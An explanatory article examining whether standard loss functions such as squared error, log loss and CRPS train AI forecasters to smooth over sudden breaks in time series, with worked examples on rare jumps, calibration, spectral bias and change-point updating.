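# Do standard loss functions train AI forecasters to smooth over sudden changes?

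## Loss functions, AI forecasters and sudden change

An AI forecaster is a computer model that uses patterns in past data to predict things like next quarter's economic growth, next week's weather or the result of an election. Developers train it on many past cases. For each case, the model makes a forecast, and a formula called the loss function compares the forecast with the outcome and gives a number that is larger for worse forecasts. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to make the average of these numbers as small as possible.

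Forecasting that recent trends will continue usually works well, because most months and years are much like the ones before. Occasionally a time series breaks, meaning that its level, growth rate or overall behaviour changes suddenly. Recessions, banking crises and pandemics all cause breaks, and jumps in the abilities of AI systems may too. Some people worry that a model trained to keep its average error low will learn to continue trends and will fail during breaks, when its users need it most.

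### The worry, and four different faults

The worry is strongest when breaks are rare. Suppose a series breaks once in 100 months. Model A is off by 0.5 points in every ordinary month and by 6 points in the month of the break, which it misses completely. Model B is off by 0.6 points in every ordinary month but predicts the break exactly. The average error is 0.555 for A and 0.594 for B, so a developer who compares averages will choose A. Each training step favours the same kind of trade-off within the model. When the data do not show whether a break is coming, squared error also favours smoother forecasts, because the forecast with the lowest average squared error lies between "the trend continues" and "the trend collapses".

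The same example also shows a weakness in the argument. If the developer squares each error before averaging, A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.36, so B is clearly better. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) notes that squared error gives disproportionate weight to large misses, while losses that grow linearly with the error give them less. Squared error, the loss usually blamed for smoothing, therefore penalizes a missed break more heavily than absolute error does. The example also assumes that B could predict the break, but no loss function can supply a warning sign that the data do not contain.

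People who complain that AI forecasters "smooth over" change may mean any of four faults. One arises when a forecast is a single number. An economy might have a 90% chance of growing by 2% next year and a 10% chance of shrinking by 4%. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional mean, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Here that is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4%, although neither possible outcome is 1.4% growth. A chart of such forecasts is smoother than the booms and slumps they are meant to predict. The model may still have the risk of recession exactly right, but a single number can't show it.

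A forecaster can also give a break too low a probability, for example by putting the chance of recession at 2% when it is really 10%. One recession cannot prove this error, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Over 200 comparable years, though, users relying on the forecaster would expect four recessions and see about twenty. Such a forecaster is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match how often the events happen.

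Slow updating shows up only after the break. Suppose inflation jumps from 2% to 8% and stays there. After three months at the new rate, a model that forecasts the average of the past twelve months will still predict 3.5%. Failing to predict the jump is excusable, but by then three months of data show the higher rate.

Over-extrapolating growth is the opposite error from smoothing over sudden changes. Suppose an epidemic doubles every week, from 100 cases to 200, 400 and 800. A model that continues the doubling predicts 12,800 cases four weeks later, but the disease runs out of people to infect and peaks at 1,200. The model predicted too much change, so a fix designed for forecasters that predict too little would increase its error.

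### Kinds of break

*A Comprehensive Survey of Regression Based Loss Functions for Time Series Forecasting* (Jadon, Patil and Jadon, 2022) divides a series into a baseline level, a trend, repeating patterns and random noise. A break can occur in the level, the trend or the repeating patterns. The level changes if, for example, a large factory closes and a region's output drops from 100 to 80, then grows at its old pace. A change in growth rate is harder to see. If growth slows from 2% a year to 0.5%, the series barely departs from its old path in the first month, but after ten years it is 14% below it.

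A change of regime is a change in the rules that a series follows. For example, a country gives up a fixed exchange rate, and its currency, which used to move by a fraction of a percent a day, begins to swing by several percent. Data from before the change are then little help in predicting the size of the swings after it. A turning point, when an economy passes from growth to recession or back, is often treated as a change of regime.

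Foreseeing a break and adapting after it are separate skills. Foreseeing a break means giving it a sensible hazard, which is the probability that it happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year, and an unremarkable forecast like this may be the best anyone can make for a break that gives no warning. Whether a break gives warning depends on the information the forecaster has. In January 2020, airline passenger numbers showed no sign of the collapse that came in March, but the news from China did, so a model that saw only passenger numbers could at best have adapted quickly.

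Adapting to sudden changes is difficult because a lasting change can at first look the same as a temporary one. One month of 8% inflation could be a data error, the effect of a one-off tax rise or the start of a new regime, and a forecaster that revises its forecasts sharply after every such month will often have to reverse the revision. Some delay is therefore reasonable, but it becomes a fault if it continues after the evidence shows that the change is lasting.

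### Six loss functions

Squared error is the traditional default. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) surveyed the 2008 volumes of leading journals and found that 21 of the 32 forecasting papers in the *International Journal of Forecasting* used it to measure accuracy, as did 58 of the 63 in *Monthly Weather Review*. Businesses made more use of percentage errors. Jadon and colleagues list fourteen losses commonly used for training and also say that practically every data scientist prefers squared error.

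The table below shows six losses for the economy that may grow by 2% or shrink by 4%. In the formulas, x is the forecast and y the outcome, p is the forecast probability of a recession, and r is 1 if the recession happens and 0 otherwise. F(t) is the forecast probability that growth will be t or less, and 1{…} is 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise.

| Loss | Formula | Forecast | Loss if growth is −4% | Loss if growth is +2% |
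|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (x − y)² | 1.4% | 29.16 | 0.36 |
| Absolute error | \|x − y\| | 1.4% | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Quantile (pinball) loss, level τ = 0.1 | (1{y ≤ x} − τ)(x − y) | 0% | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Log loss | −ln(probability given to what happened) | p = 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| Brier score | (p − r)² | p = 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| CRPS | ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt | 10% on −4%, 90% on +2% | 4.86 | 0.06 |

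Squared error, absolute error and quantile loss all score a single number. In quantile loss, that number is a value that the outcome should fall below with a given probability, such as one time in ten for a 10% quantile. In the example, growth has a 10% chance of being negative, so zero is a 10% quantile. At this level, the loss penalizes an outcome below the quantile nine times as much per point as an outcome above it, which keeps the best forecast low. At the 50% level, it penalizes both sides equally and is half the absolute error.

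Log loss and the Brier score apply to probabilities, and they differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. If the forecaster had given the recession a probability of 0.1%, the Brier score would have risen only from 0.81 to just under its maximum of 1. The log loss, which has no maximum, would have tripled to 6.9. Some papers, including *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024), use the name "Brier score" for squared error on any numerical outcome, but the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950 for probabilities.

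The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, scores a whole distribution for a numerical outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain it as the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. For each threshold t, the Brier score compares the forecast probability that growth will be t or less with what happened. In the recession case, growth was t or less for every threshold between −4 and 2. The forecast gave each of these a probability of 10%, so the Brier score is 0.81 across a range of six points, and the CRPS is 6 × 0.81 = 4.86.

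CRPS penalizes forecasts far from the outcome less heavily than log loss does. *MVG-CRPS* (2024), a paper on training losses for probabilistic models, notes that CRPS grows in proportion to the error. For a normal distribution of fixed width, log loss grows with the square of the error, not exponentially as the paper says.

Log loss, the Brier score and CRPS are all proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. If the real chance of recession is 10%, a forecaster that reports 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.090, and one that reports 2% has an expected score of 0.096 (lower is better). *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that squared error and absolute error are also proper if the single number forecast is the mean of the forecast distribution for squared error and the median for absolute error. A proper score therefore does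 not reward a forecaster for understating the chance of a break, however rare breaks are.

### Kinds of AI forecaster

Numerical networks use the past values of one or more series to predict future values. Many learn from a single collection of data. Jadon and colleagues, for instance, compared losses on a network called the Temporal Fusion Transformer, using separate data sets for electricity use, road traffic, grocery sales and market volatility. A time-series foundation model is a larger network pretrained on many series from different fields, so that users can apply it to a new series without retraining. Losses vary from model to model, so a modern numerical forecaster does not necessarily minimise squared error. Google trained the first version of its TimesFM model on squared error. Amazon's Chronos sorts values into about 4,000 bins and is trained with log loss on the correct bin, while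 its successor, Chronos-Bolt, uses quantile loss.

AI weather models learn from decades of reconstructed global weather. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then feeds its predictions back in to forecast up to ten days ahead. Its loss is a squared error, weighted by place, height and variable. When the position of a storm is uncertain, the forecast with the lowest squared error is again smooth, showing a broad, weak storm that is the average of many sharp ones in different places. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has since trained a model on a version of CRPS, which scores a set of possible forecasts together and so lets each one stay sharp. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, CRPS is the most popular score in meteorology for judging forecasts of numerical quantities.

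Language-model forecasters work differently. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the usual design as a frontier model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that guides it through a long research process. Alexander asked one, made by the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5–10%.

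A language model is first pretrained on text, using log loss on the next word (strictly, the next word or piece of a word). Log loss is a proper score, but here it scores predictions about text, not events. Newspapers write far more about a crash than about an ordinary trading day, and most accounts of a crisis date from after it began. A model that has learned exactly how often "crash" follows "the market will" has learned what people write, but has not yet been scored on whether markets crash. The argument about average forecast error therefore does not carry over directly to language models, and if their forecasts are too smooth, pretraining loss alone does not explain why.

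Some developers do add a loss on forecasts. They ask the model for probabilities on questions whose answers are now known, giving it only information from before the answer. They then train it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. The reward is typically the Brier score or log loss with the sign reversed. The argument about average error applies to these models too, but in the form that concerns probabilities rather than smooth lines.

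### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasters are now roughly as good as the best people. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus, has people and AI systems answer about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars. An AI system won the Cup for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), though luck can greatly affect the result with so few questions.

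Wilson (2026) makes a more careful comparison in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, setting a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus against a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance easily explains (p = 0.935). They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion on a separate test, ForecastBench, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, though the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024.

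All of these results are averages over many questions, and an average can hide a run of missed breaks, as it did for Model A. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) names AI itself as the field where the usual methods seem to fail. That summer, top forecasters had put only a 5% chance on AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. AI then solved one. A single surprise like this is weak evidence, since well-calibrated forecasts of 5% come true one time in twenty. Stronger evidence is Alexander's report that the best forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would advance year after year. Human forecasters made this mistake as well as machines, and the humans were not trained by minimising squared error, so the loss function cannot be the whole explanation.

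## Work out what each loss asks for

One way to find out how much smoothing a loss function causes by itself is to imagine a perfect forecaster. It knows the true probability of every outcome and always gives the forecast with the lowest expected loss. If its forecasts still look smooth, bad training and scarce data cannot be the reason.

Suppose a forecaster must predict a series that starts at zero and rises by 1 a month. Each month there is also a 5% chance that the series jumps by an extra 20, which can happen only once and is permanent. After six months, the series is at 6 if it hasn't jumped, with probability 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735, or at 26 if it has, with probability 0.265. The forecaster has all this information but gets no warning of the jump.

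### Squared error and the mean

Call the forecast x, the outcome Y and the mean of the possible outcomes m. The error x − Y is the sum of x − m, which the forecaster controls, and m − Y, which averages zero. Squaring the error and averaging over the possible outcomes gives

E[(x − Y)²] = (x − m)² + Var(Y)

because the cross term averages zero. The forecaster cannot change the variance of the outcome, Var(Y), so the best it can do is to set x = m. For month six, the mean is 0.735 × 6 + 0.265 × 26 = 11.3.

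| Forecast for month six | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (no jump) | 106 | 5.3 |
| 11.3 (the mean) | 78 | 7.8 |
| 26 (jump) | 294 | 14.7 |

The forecast of 11.3 is certain to be wrong, by 5.3 if the series has not jumped and by 14.7 if it has. It still has the lowest expected squared error because it rules out an error of 20.

For month n, the mean is n + 20(1 − 0.95ⁿ). This forecast rises by 2 in the first month and 1.95 in the second, then gradually slows towards 1 a month. The real series rises by 21 in the month of the jump and by 1 in every other month. The forecast spreads the jump over many months because its date is uncertain. If the jump could come only in month four, say at a scheduled central bank meeting, and had the same total probability of 0.265, the forecast would still rise suddenly, from 3 in month three to 9.3 in month four, though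 by less than the real jump.

Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) make the same point about time-series foundation models in *Foundation Model Forecasts*. They stress that the smoothness of a line drawn through successive means is mathematically correct, not a defect of the model. It is a mistake to read the line as a path the series might follow.

Squared error still moves the forecast above the trend, however. By month six the forecast is 5.3 higher than the trend, which is the size of the jump times the probability that it has happened by then. The one-month-ahead forecast is also above the trend, with a predicted rise of 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 every month until the jump comes. It is 1 too high in each ordinary month and 19 too low in the month of the jump. Since a 5% hazard means 19 ordinary months for every jump, these errors cancel on average. Someone who checked the forecasts during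 a calm year would see only the errors of 1 and would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was biased upwards.

### Why good forecasts vary less than outcomes

A standard identity, the law of total variance, says how much flatter a series of ideal point forecasts should be than the outcomes:

variance of outcomes = variance of the conditional means + average variance that remains around them

Suppose the forecaster makes half of its six-month forecasts before the jump and half after it. It forecasts a rise of 11.3 before the jump and 6 afterwards. These forecasts have a variance of 7, while the actual rises have a variance of 46. The difference of 39 comes from uncertainty about whether a series that has not yet jumped will do so.

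*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result in another form to explain why AI weather models blur storms. If the outcomes have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the forecasts have mean 0, standard deviation s and correlation ρ with the outcomes, the expected squared error is s² + 1 − 2sρ, which is lowest when s = ρ. At a correlation of 0.6, forecasts that vary 60% as much as the outcomes have an expected squared error of 0.64, while forecasts that vary as much as the outcomes have one of 0.80. A developer who compares squared errors will therefore prefer the flatter forecasts, and a chart of flat forecasts does not by itself show a fault. The forecaster is too smooth only if s is less than ρ.

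### Absolute error and the median

Raising a forecast by a small amount increases the absolute error if the outcome is below it and reduces the error by the same amount if the outcome is above it. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above it than below. The best forecast is the median, which has half the probability on each side.

For month six the median is 6, because the series has probably not jumped by then. The median stays on the trend until month 14, the first month by which a jump is more likely than not, so the best forecast is 13 for month 13 and 34 for month 14. This does not mean that the forecaster expects the jump to happen in month 14 itself. At a hazard of 1% a month, the median would stay on the trend for 68 months. A forecaster that looks only one month ahead will never predict the jump, however often it updates.

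Minimizing absolute error therefore keeps forecasts closer to the trend than minimizing squared error does. A developer who switches to absolute error to get sharper forecasts will get them, but before month 14 those forecasts will predict no change.

The absolute percentage error divides each error by the outcome. Gneiting shows that the best forecast is again a median, but of a distribution in which each outcome's probability is divided by the outcome's size. This gives large outcomes less weight, so in the example the forecast stays on the trend until month 22. With a crash instead of an upward jump, the forecast would leave the trend early.

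Gneiting also ran a simulation to show how misleading a score can be if it does not match the forecast. It covered 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" who knew the process behind the prices forecast the true mean each day, a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05 and an "optimist" always forecast 5. The statistician had by far the lowest squared error. But the pessimist had the lowest absolute error, 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest relative error, which divides the error by the forecast. When the statistician used the same knowledge to forecast the median, the statistician's absolute error fell to 0.86.

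Gneiting concludes that anyone who requests a point forecast should say in advance which loss will score it, or which feature of the distribution they want. Even if they ask for the median, the right forecast for month six is 6 whether a jump is impossible or has a 49% probability.

### Log loss, CRPS and the whole distribution

If the true probability of a jump is q and the forecaster reports p, its expected log loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is lowest only at p = q. For month six, a forecaster that reports the true probability of 26.5% has an expected log loss of 0.58, compared with 0.83 for one that reports 5% because it confuses the monthly hazard with the six-month probability.

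Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that log loss and CRPS are strictly proper, meaning that the true distribution is the only forecast with the best expected score. (For CRPS, the distribution must have a finite mean.) Squared error applied to a distribution's mean is proper but not strictly proper, so a forecaster that is certain of 11.3 scores the same as one that gives the correct odds on 6 and 26, whose mean is also 11.3.

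The best forecast for month six under log loss or CRPS therefore has two separate peaks, with nothing between them. Many models cannot produce this shape because they are built to output a normal distribution, or bell curve. The best bell curve under log loss has the correct mean (11.3) and standard deviation (8.8), so it peaks at a value the series cannot take. Its expected CRPS is 5.1, compared with 3.9 for the two-peaked forecast. When the forecasts assign a probability to each whole number, its expected log loss is 3.6, compared with 0.6. The smoothing here comes from restricting the output to a bell curve, and both losses penalize it.

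Log loss and CRPS differ more when the forecaster misjudges the size of the jump. Suppose it puts 73.5% on 6 and 26.5% on 24, and the series reaches 26. The log loss is infinite, because the forecast gave 26 no probability. The CRPS is 11.7, only slightly worse than the 10.8 it would have been with the 26.5% on 26. Gneiting and Raftery think such credit for near misses is particularly desirable when a distribution has several peaks.

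A correct probability forecast can also look smooth when plotted over time. If the hazard is 5% every month, the chance that the series has jumped is 5% after one month, 9.8% after two and 14.3% after three, and it keeps rising smoothly. If a month passes without a jump, the curve starts again at 5%. The same curve would be wrong after news that raised the hazard to, say, 30%.

### Scores that reward denying a break

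A few scores do reward a forecaster for hiding the risk of a break. One is the probability the forecast gave to what happened, where higher is better. If the chance of a jump is 26.5%, reporting that chance gives an expected score of 0.735² + 0.265² = 0.61, while ruling out a jump gives 0.735. Gneiting and Raftery list this "linear score" among those that are not proper, despite its appeal. They also criticize a criterion for choosing between statistical models that adds the forecast's own variance to the squared error. Lower is better under that criterion, but honest odds have an expected score of 156, while a forecast of 11.3 with complete certainty has one of 78.

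CRPS can have a similar effect if a developer estimates it from only a few samples. Some models produce random possible futures instead of a formula for the distribution. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PathFM*, note that the usual estimate of CRPS from such samples can favour forecasts with too little spread. The jump example shows how large this bias can be. If the model draws m independent samples for month six, each with a probability p of containing the jump, its expected loss is

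20 × [(p − q)² + p(1 − p)/m + q(1 − q)]

The middle term penalizes random differences between the samples, and a model can reduce it by making the jump rarer. With two samples, the loss is lowest when the model gives the jump a probability of 0.03, although the true probability is 0.265. With eight samples, the loss is lowest at 0.23, but a model with the lowest expected loss would still never show a jump whose true probability was below 1 in 16. A corrected version, called fair CRPS, removes the middle term. Yao and colleagues use it to train their model with eight samples.

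### When errors have unequal costs

Squared and absolute error penalize a forecast that is 5 too high as much as one that is 5 too low. In practice, an error in one direction is often worse. For example, a hospital that prepares for too few patients does more harm than one with some empty beds. Granger (1969) argued in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* that the costs of forecast errors in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and are often not symmetric.

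Granger also proved that, under fairly general conditions, the mean is the best forecast for any symmetric loss function if the distribution of outcomes is symmetric with a single peak. A developer's choice between squared and absolute error may therefore matter little in ordinary times, but it becomes important when a possible break makes the distribution lopsided.

Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, work out the best forecasts for two loss functions that can penalize low and high forecasts differently. The simpler one is quantile loss in another form. Each point by which the forecast is too low adds a to the loss, and each point by which it is too high adds b. The best forecast is the quantile at level a/(a + b). For month six in the jump example, this quantile is 6 if a/(a + b) is below 0.735 and 26 if it is above. The forecaster should therefore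 predict the jump if the penalty per point for being too low is more than 2.8 times the penalty for being too high. One month ahead, where a jump has only a 5% probability, the ratio would have to exceed 19. Under such a loss, the best forecasts will often predict jumps that do not come.

In their other case, the loss rises exponentially when the forecast is too low but roughly in proportion to the error when it is too high. If the outcome has a normal distribution with variance σ², the best forecast is the mean plus cσ²/2, where c measures how lopsided the loss is. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples that correction, so a good forecast can rise sharply when risk grows, even if the expected outcome has not changed. Granger had suggested adding a constant correction as a practical shortcut, but Christoffersen and Diebold find that in very calm periods this can do worse than no correction.

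Few forecasters know how much different errors would hurt each person who uses their forecasts. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, concludes that forecasts based on conditional means are best only in a very limited class of situations, and that forecasters generally need to provide the whole distribution. Each user can then take the quantile or average that suits their needs. Banks often want to know the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, which is hard to get without the whole distribution. Gneiting proves that no loss function that scores this number alone has the correct value as its best forecast, so a developer can't train a model to output it as simply as a mean or a quantile.

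### What separate dates leave out

A forecaster can give the correct distribution for every month and still leave out how the months are connected. The original series jumps once and stays up. A second series could have the same probabilities in each month but be drawn independently each time, so it could rise and fall back repeatedly. If both are 20 above the trend in month five, the original is certain to be there in month six, while the second has only a 26.5% chance. The chance of being above the trend at some point in the first six months is 26.5% for the original and 66% for the second. A loss that scores each month separately gives a forecast of lasting jumps and a forecast of brief spikes the same score if their monthly probabilities match.

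Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any set of continuous distributions for two or more dates, at least two ways of linking the dates give different probabilities for events that depend on the whole path. They warn that treating the dates as independent usually makes spells of high or low values look too short.

Epidemic forecasts show how much this can matter. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary island of a million people who know everything about a coming virus except when it will arrive. The island's epidemiologists simulate the same outbreak with many different starting dates, then summarize the results separately for each day. The summary suggests a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 infections, although every simulated outbreak peaks above 4,000. On any given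 day most of the outbreaks are not at their peak, so the daily ranges are too low to show how high the peak will be. The same thing happened in simulations of Danish hospital admissions for COVID-19. In one set of 500 curves, 67% of the peaks were above the 75th percentile for their day.

Sampled paths provide the missing information. A thousand paths from the perfect forecaster would each rise by 1 a month, and about 265 of them would contain a single step of 20 within six months. Their average would still be the smooth ramp, but a user could see how many paths cross a threshold, when they first cross it and how long they stay above it. Juul and colleagues recommend such statistics for hospitals, for example the share of simulated epidemics with at least 300 new patients a day for 20 days in a row.

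Most leading time-series models do not provide paths. According to Yao and colleagues, Amazon's Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM-3 and Toto-2.0 all give quantiles for each date separately. Amazon's original Chronos did sample paths, but Amazon's researchers found quantiles faster and more accurate. Quantiles can completely hide an unlikely break. In the jump example, a model that gives the nine quantiles from 10% to 90% puts all nine on the trend for the first two months, because the chance of a jump by then is still below 10%. In month three, the top quantile rises to 20 points above the trend.

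Yao and colleagues built PathFM, a model that turns random noise into complete paths and can produce 32 of them in about a twentieth of a second. They tested it on the Lorenz system, a set of equations whose solution switches unpredictably between two loops. A path sampled from PathFM kept switching, while the forecast from a version of Chronos-2 trained further on such systems stopped swinging within 256 steps.

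The advantage was much smaller on ordinary data. Yao and colleagues built paths for the quantile models too, for instance by assuming that neighbouring dates would be as closely linked in the future as in the past. On a benchmark of 94 forecasting tasks that scores whole paths, the larger version of PathFM then scored 0.546 and TimesFM-3 scored 0.545, but the difference is not statistically significant. Someone who has only quantiles can therefore often reconstruct useful paths from a series' history. This is riskier for a series that has never had a lasting jump, because its history does not show whether it would stay at a new level after a jump or fall back.

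## Check what the training data can teach about breaks

Unlike a perfect forecaster, a real model has to estimate the chance of a break each month from training data. Its estimate can be badly wrong even if its loss function is a proper scoring rule, because such a rule does not guarantee that a network will learn the true probabilities from a limited number of examples.

### How little a rare break weighs

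Suppose the true chance of a break is 1% and the model says 0.1%. The error raises its expected Brier score by the squared difference between the two probabilities, (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. If q is the true probability and p the forecast, the error raises the expected log loss by

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which here is 0.014 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). The same model might also say 40% for an everyday event with a true chance of 50%, such as tomorrow being warmer than today.

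| Error | Excess Brier score | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Says 0.1% for a break, truth is 1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| Says 40% for an everyday event, truth is 50% | 0.01 | 0.020 |

Correcting the everyday forecast improves the Brier score about 120 times as much as correcting the forecast of the break, but it improves the log loss only 1.5 times as much. Many users would care more about the break, because the model has missed nine tenths of the risk.

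The training steps can be even more unequal. A network usually computes a number that can take any value, then converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. Each training step changes that number in proportion to the slope of the loss. For log loss, the expected slope is p − q, which is 11 times as steep for the everyday error as for the error about the break. For the Brier score, it is 2(p − q)p(1 − p), which is about 2,700 times as steep, because p(1 − p) is close to zero when the forecast is near zero. A model trained on the Brier score will therefore be very slow to raise a probability that has fallen too low.

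A large network with plenty of data and training time can correct both errors, so the imbalance matters most when the network is small or when data or training time is limited. Some developers count each rare event several times in the loss, which speeds up learning but changes which forecast scores best. If each break counts ten times and the true chance of a break is 1%, the forecast with the lowest expected weighted log loss is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.99) = 9.2%. The developer then has to divide the forecast odds by ten to recover the 1%.

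### Too few breaks to learn from

At a hazard of 1% a month, there is a 37% chance that 100 months of data contain no break. The hazard that best fits data with no breaks is zero, and a model that learned it would have an infinite log loss when a break came. Statisticians avoid this by adding a small amount to the counts of breaks and calm months. The KT estimator, a standard method, adds half to each, which gives a hazard of 0.5/101, or about 0.5%. Adding one to each would give almost 1%. With no breaks in the data, the estimate depends mostly on how much the statistician chooses to add.

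The excess log loss also shows how much data a developer needs to detect a wrong hazard. Each month provides, on average, 0.014 nats of evidence for a hazard of 1% over one of 0.1%. At that rate, it takes about 213 months, or nearly 18 years, to reach odds of 20 to 1. Almost all the evidence for the higher hazard comes from the breaks, each of which multiplies the odds by ten.

Training on thousands of series helps less than it seems to if they all break at once. The 2020 pandemic appears in the passenger numbers of hundreds of airports, but it is only one event for estimating how often pandemics happen. A developer should therefore count separate events rather than rows of data.

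### Why training favours gentle responses

Even if the data contain breaks with a clear warning sign, a model may respond to the sign too weakly. One reason is regularisation, a penalty that developers add to the loss to discourage large weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and so to stop the model from fitting noise. Suppose a warning sign appears in 1% of months and a fall of 6 points always follows. The model forecasts a fall of w when it sees the sign and no change otherwise. With squared error and a penalty of 0.01w², training minimises

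0.01(6 − w)² + 0.01w²

and the best w is 3, half the true fall. If the sign appeared in half of all months, the same penalty would reduce w only to 5.9.

*Proofs and additional experiments on Second order techniques for learning time-series* (Osogami, 2021) shows that the standard penalty also shrinks a variable's effect more when the developer records the variable in units that make its values smaller. Osogami's alternative scales the penalty to the size of each variable in recent data, so it would shrink the response to a rare sign and a common one by the same proportion. The gain was small in a test on 235 years of monthly sunspot numbers, where the lowest typical error was 16.31 with the new penalty and 16.38 with the standard one. Some shrinkage is reasonable, because a sign that has preceded only two crises may have done so by chance.

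Another reason is spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn slow variation before fast variation. Any curve is a sum of waves. The slow waves give its broad shape, and the fast ones are needed for sharp corners and jumps. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves of different frequencies. It learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as large as the slowest. Small random changes to the trained weights also damaged the fast waves more than the slow ones.

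*Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes the usual explanation. Gradient descent, the standard training method, typically reduces the error in slow waves much faster than the error in fast ones. For example, if each step removes 50% of the error in a slow wave and 0.5% of the error in a fast one, ten steps remove 99.9% of the error in the slow wave but only about 5% in the fast one.

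*FreIE* (2025) reports the same tendency in both linear and nonlinear forecasting models. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, find that the tendency also depends on how a model reads its input. Many models group consecutive values into "patches" and process each patch as a unit. On a series combining a slow wave and a fast one, a version of Chronos-Bolt with patches of 16 values largely failed to forecast the fast wave, while a version that read single values did much better.

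However, spectral bias is weaker evidence about breaks than it first appears. In the sine-wave experiment, "fast" describes how sharply the output changes when the input changes. A forecaster that repeats the last value is a very smooth function of its input, yet its forecasts reproduce every jump in full, one month late. The bias matters more for a rule like "predict a crisis once debt passes a certain level", where a small change in the input should change the forecast a lot.

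Spectral bias also mainly affects the order in which a network learns, with slow-varying patterns before fast-varying ones, so longer training can reduce it. Developers often stop early because with further training the network would fit noise. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, Rahaman and colleagues added fast-varying noise to the training targets, and the network scored best on new images before it had learned the noise. Stopping early keeps a forecaster from learning noise, but may also keep it from learning real sharp changes.

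### Updating after a break, by hand

A coin example shows how quickly a forecaster should respond to a break. The coin lands heads 90% of the time but may at some point switch permanently to 10% heads. Before each flip, the forecaster raises its probability that the coin has switched from s to s + (1 − s)h, where h is the hazard, the chance that a coin that hasn't yet switched does so before that flip. If the flip is a tail, the forecaster then multiplies the odds of a switch by nine, because a tail is nine times as likely after the switch as before it. The table shows the results for a run of tails, starting from certainty that the coin has not yet switched.

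| Tails in a row | Probability of a switch, hazard 1% | Probability of a switch, hazard 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 48% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 89% | 8% |
| 4 | 99% | 42% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 87% |

A forecaster with a hazard of 1% assigns a probability of nearly 90% to a switch after three tails. One with a hazard of 0.01% needs five tails to reach a similar probability. One with a hazard of zero never changes its forecast, however many tails come up. All three use the same rule and could have been trained with the same loss, so the difference in delay comes entirely from the hazard.

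In this example, a hazard 100 times too low adds only two flips to the delay, because each tail is strong evidence. The delay is much longer when the data are noisy. If the coin switches from 60% heads to 40%, each tail multiplies the odds of a switch by only 1.5, and about 40% of flips after the switch are still heads. The same mistake about the hazard then adds roughly 57 flips, or nearly five years of monthly data.

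The forecaster usually does not know what the new regime will look like. Bayesian online change-point detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay published in 2007, handles this by assigning a probability to every possible date of the last break. For each date, it forecasts from only the data since then. It then averages these forecasts, weighted by the dates' probabilities.

A simpler method called fixed share switches between existing forecasters. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced it in 1995, and *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) notes that its running time grows only in proportion to the number of outcomes and the number of forecasters. All forecasters start with equal weight. After each outcome, the algorithm multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave the outcome, then rescales the weights to add to 1. It then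 takes a fixed share α of every weight and divides the total equally among the forecasters. This keeps every weight above a minimum, so a forecaster that did badly for years can regain influence quickly after a break.

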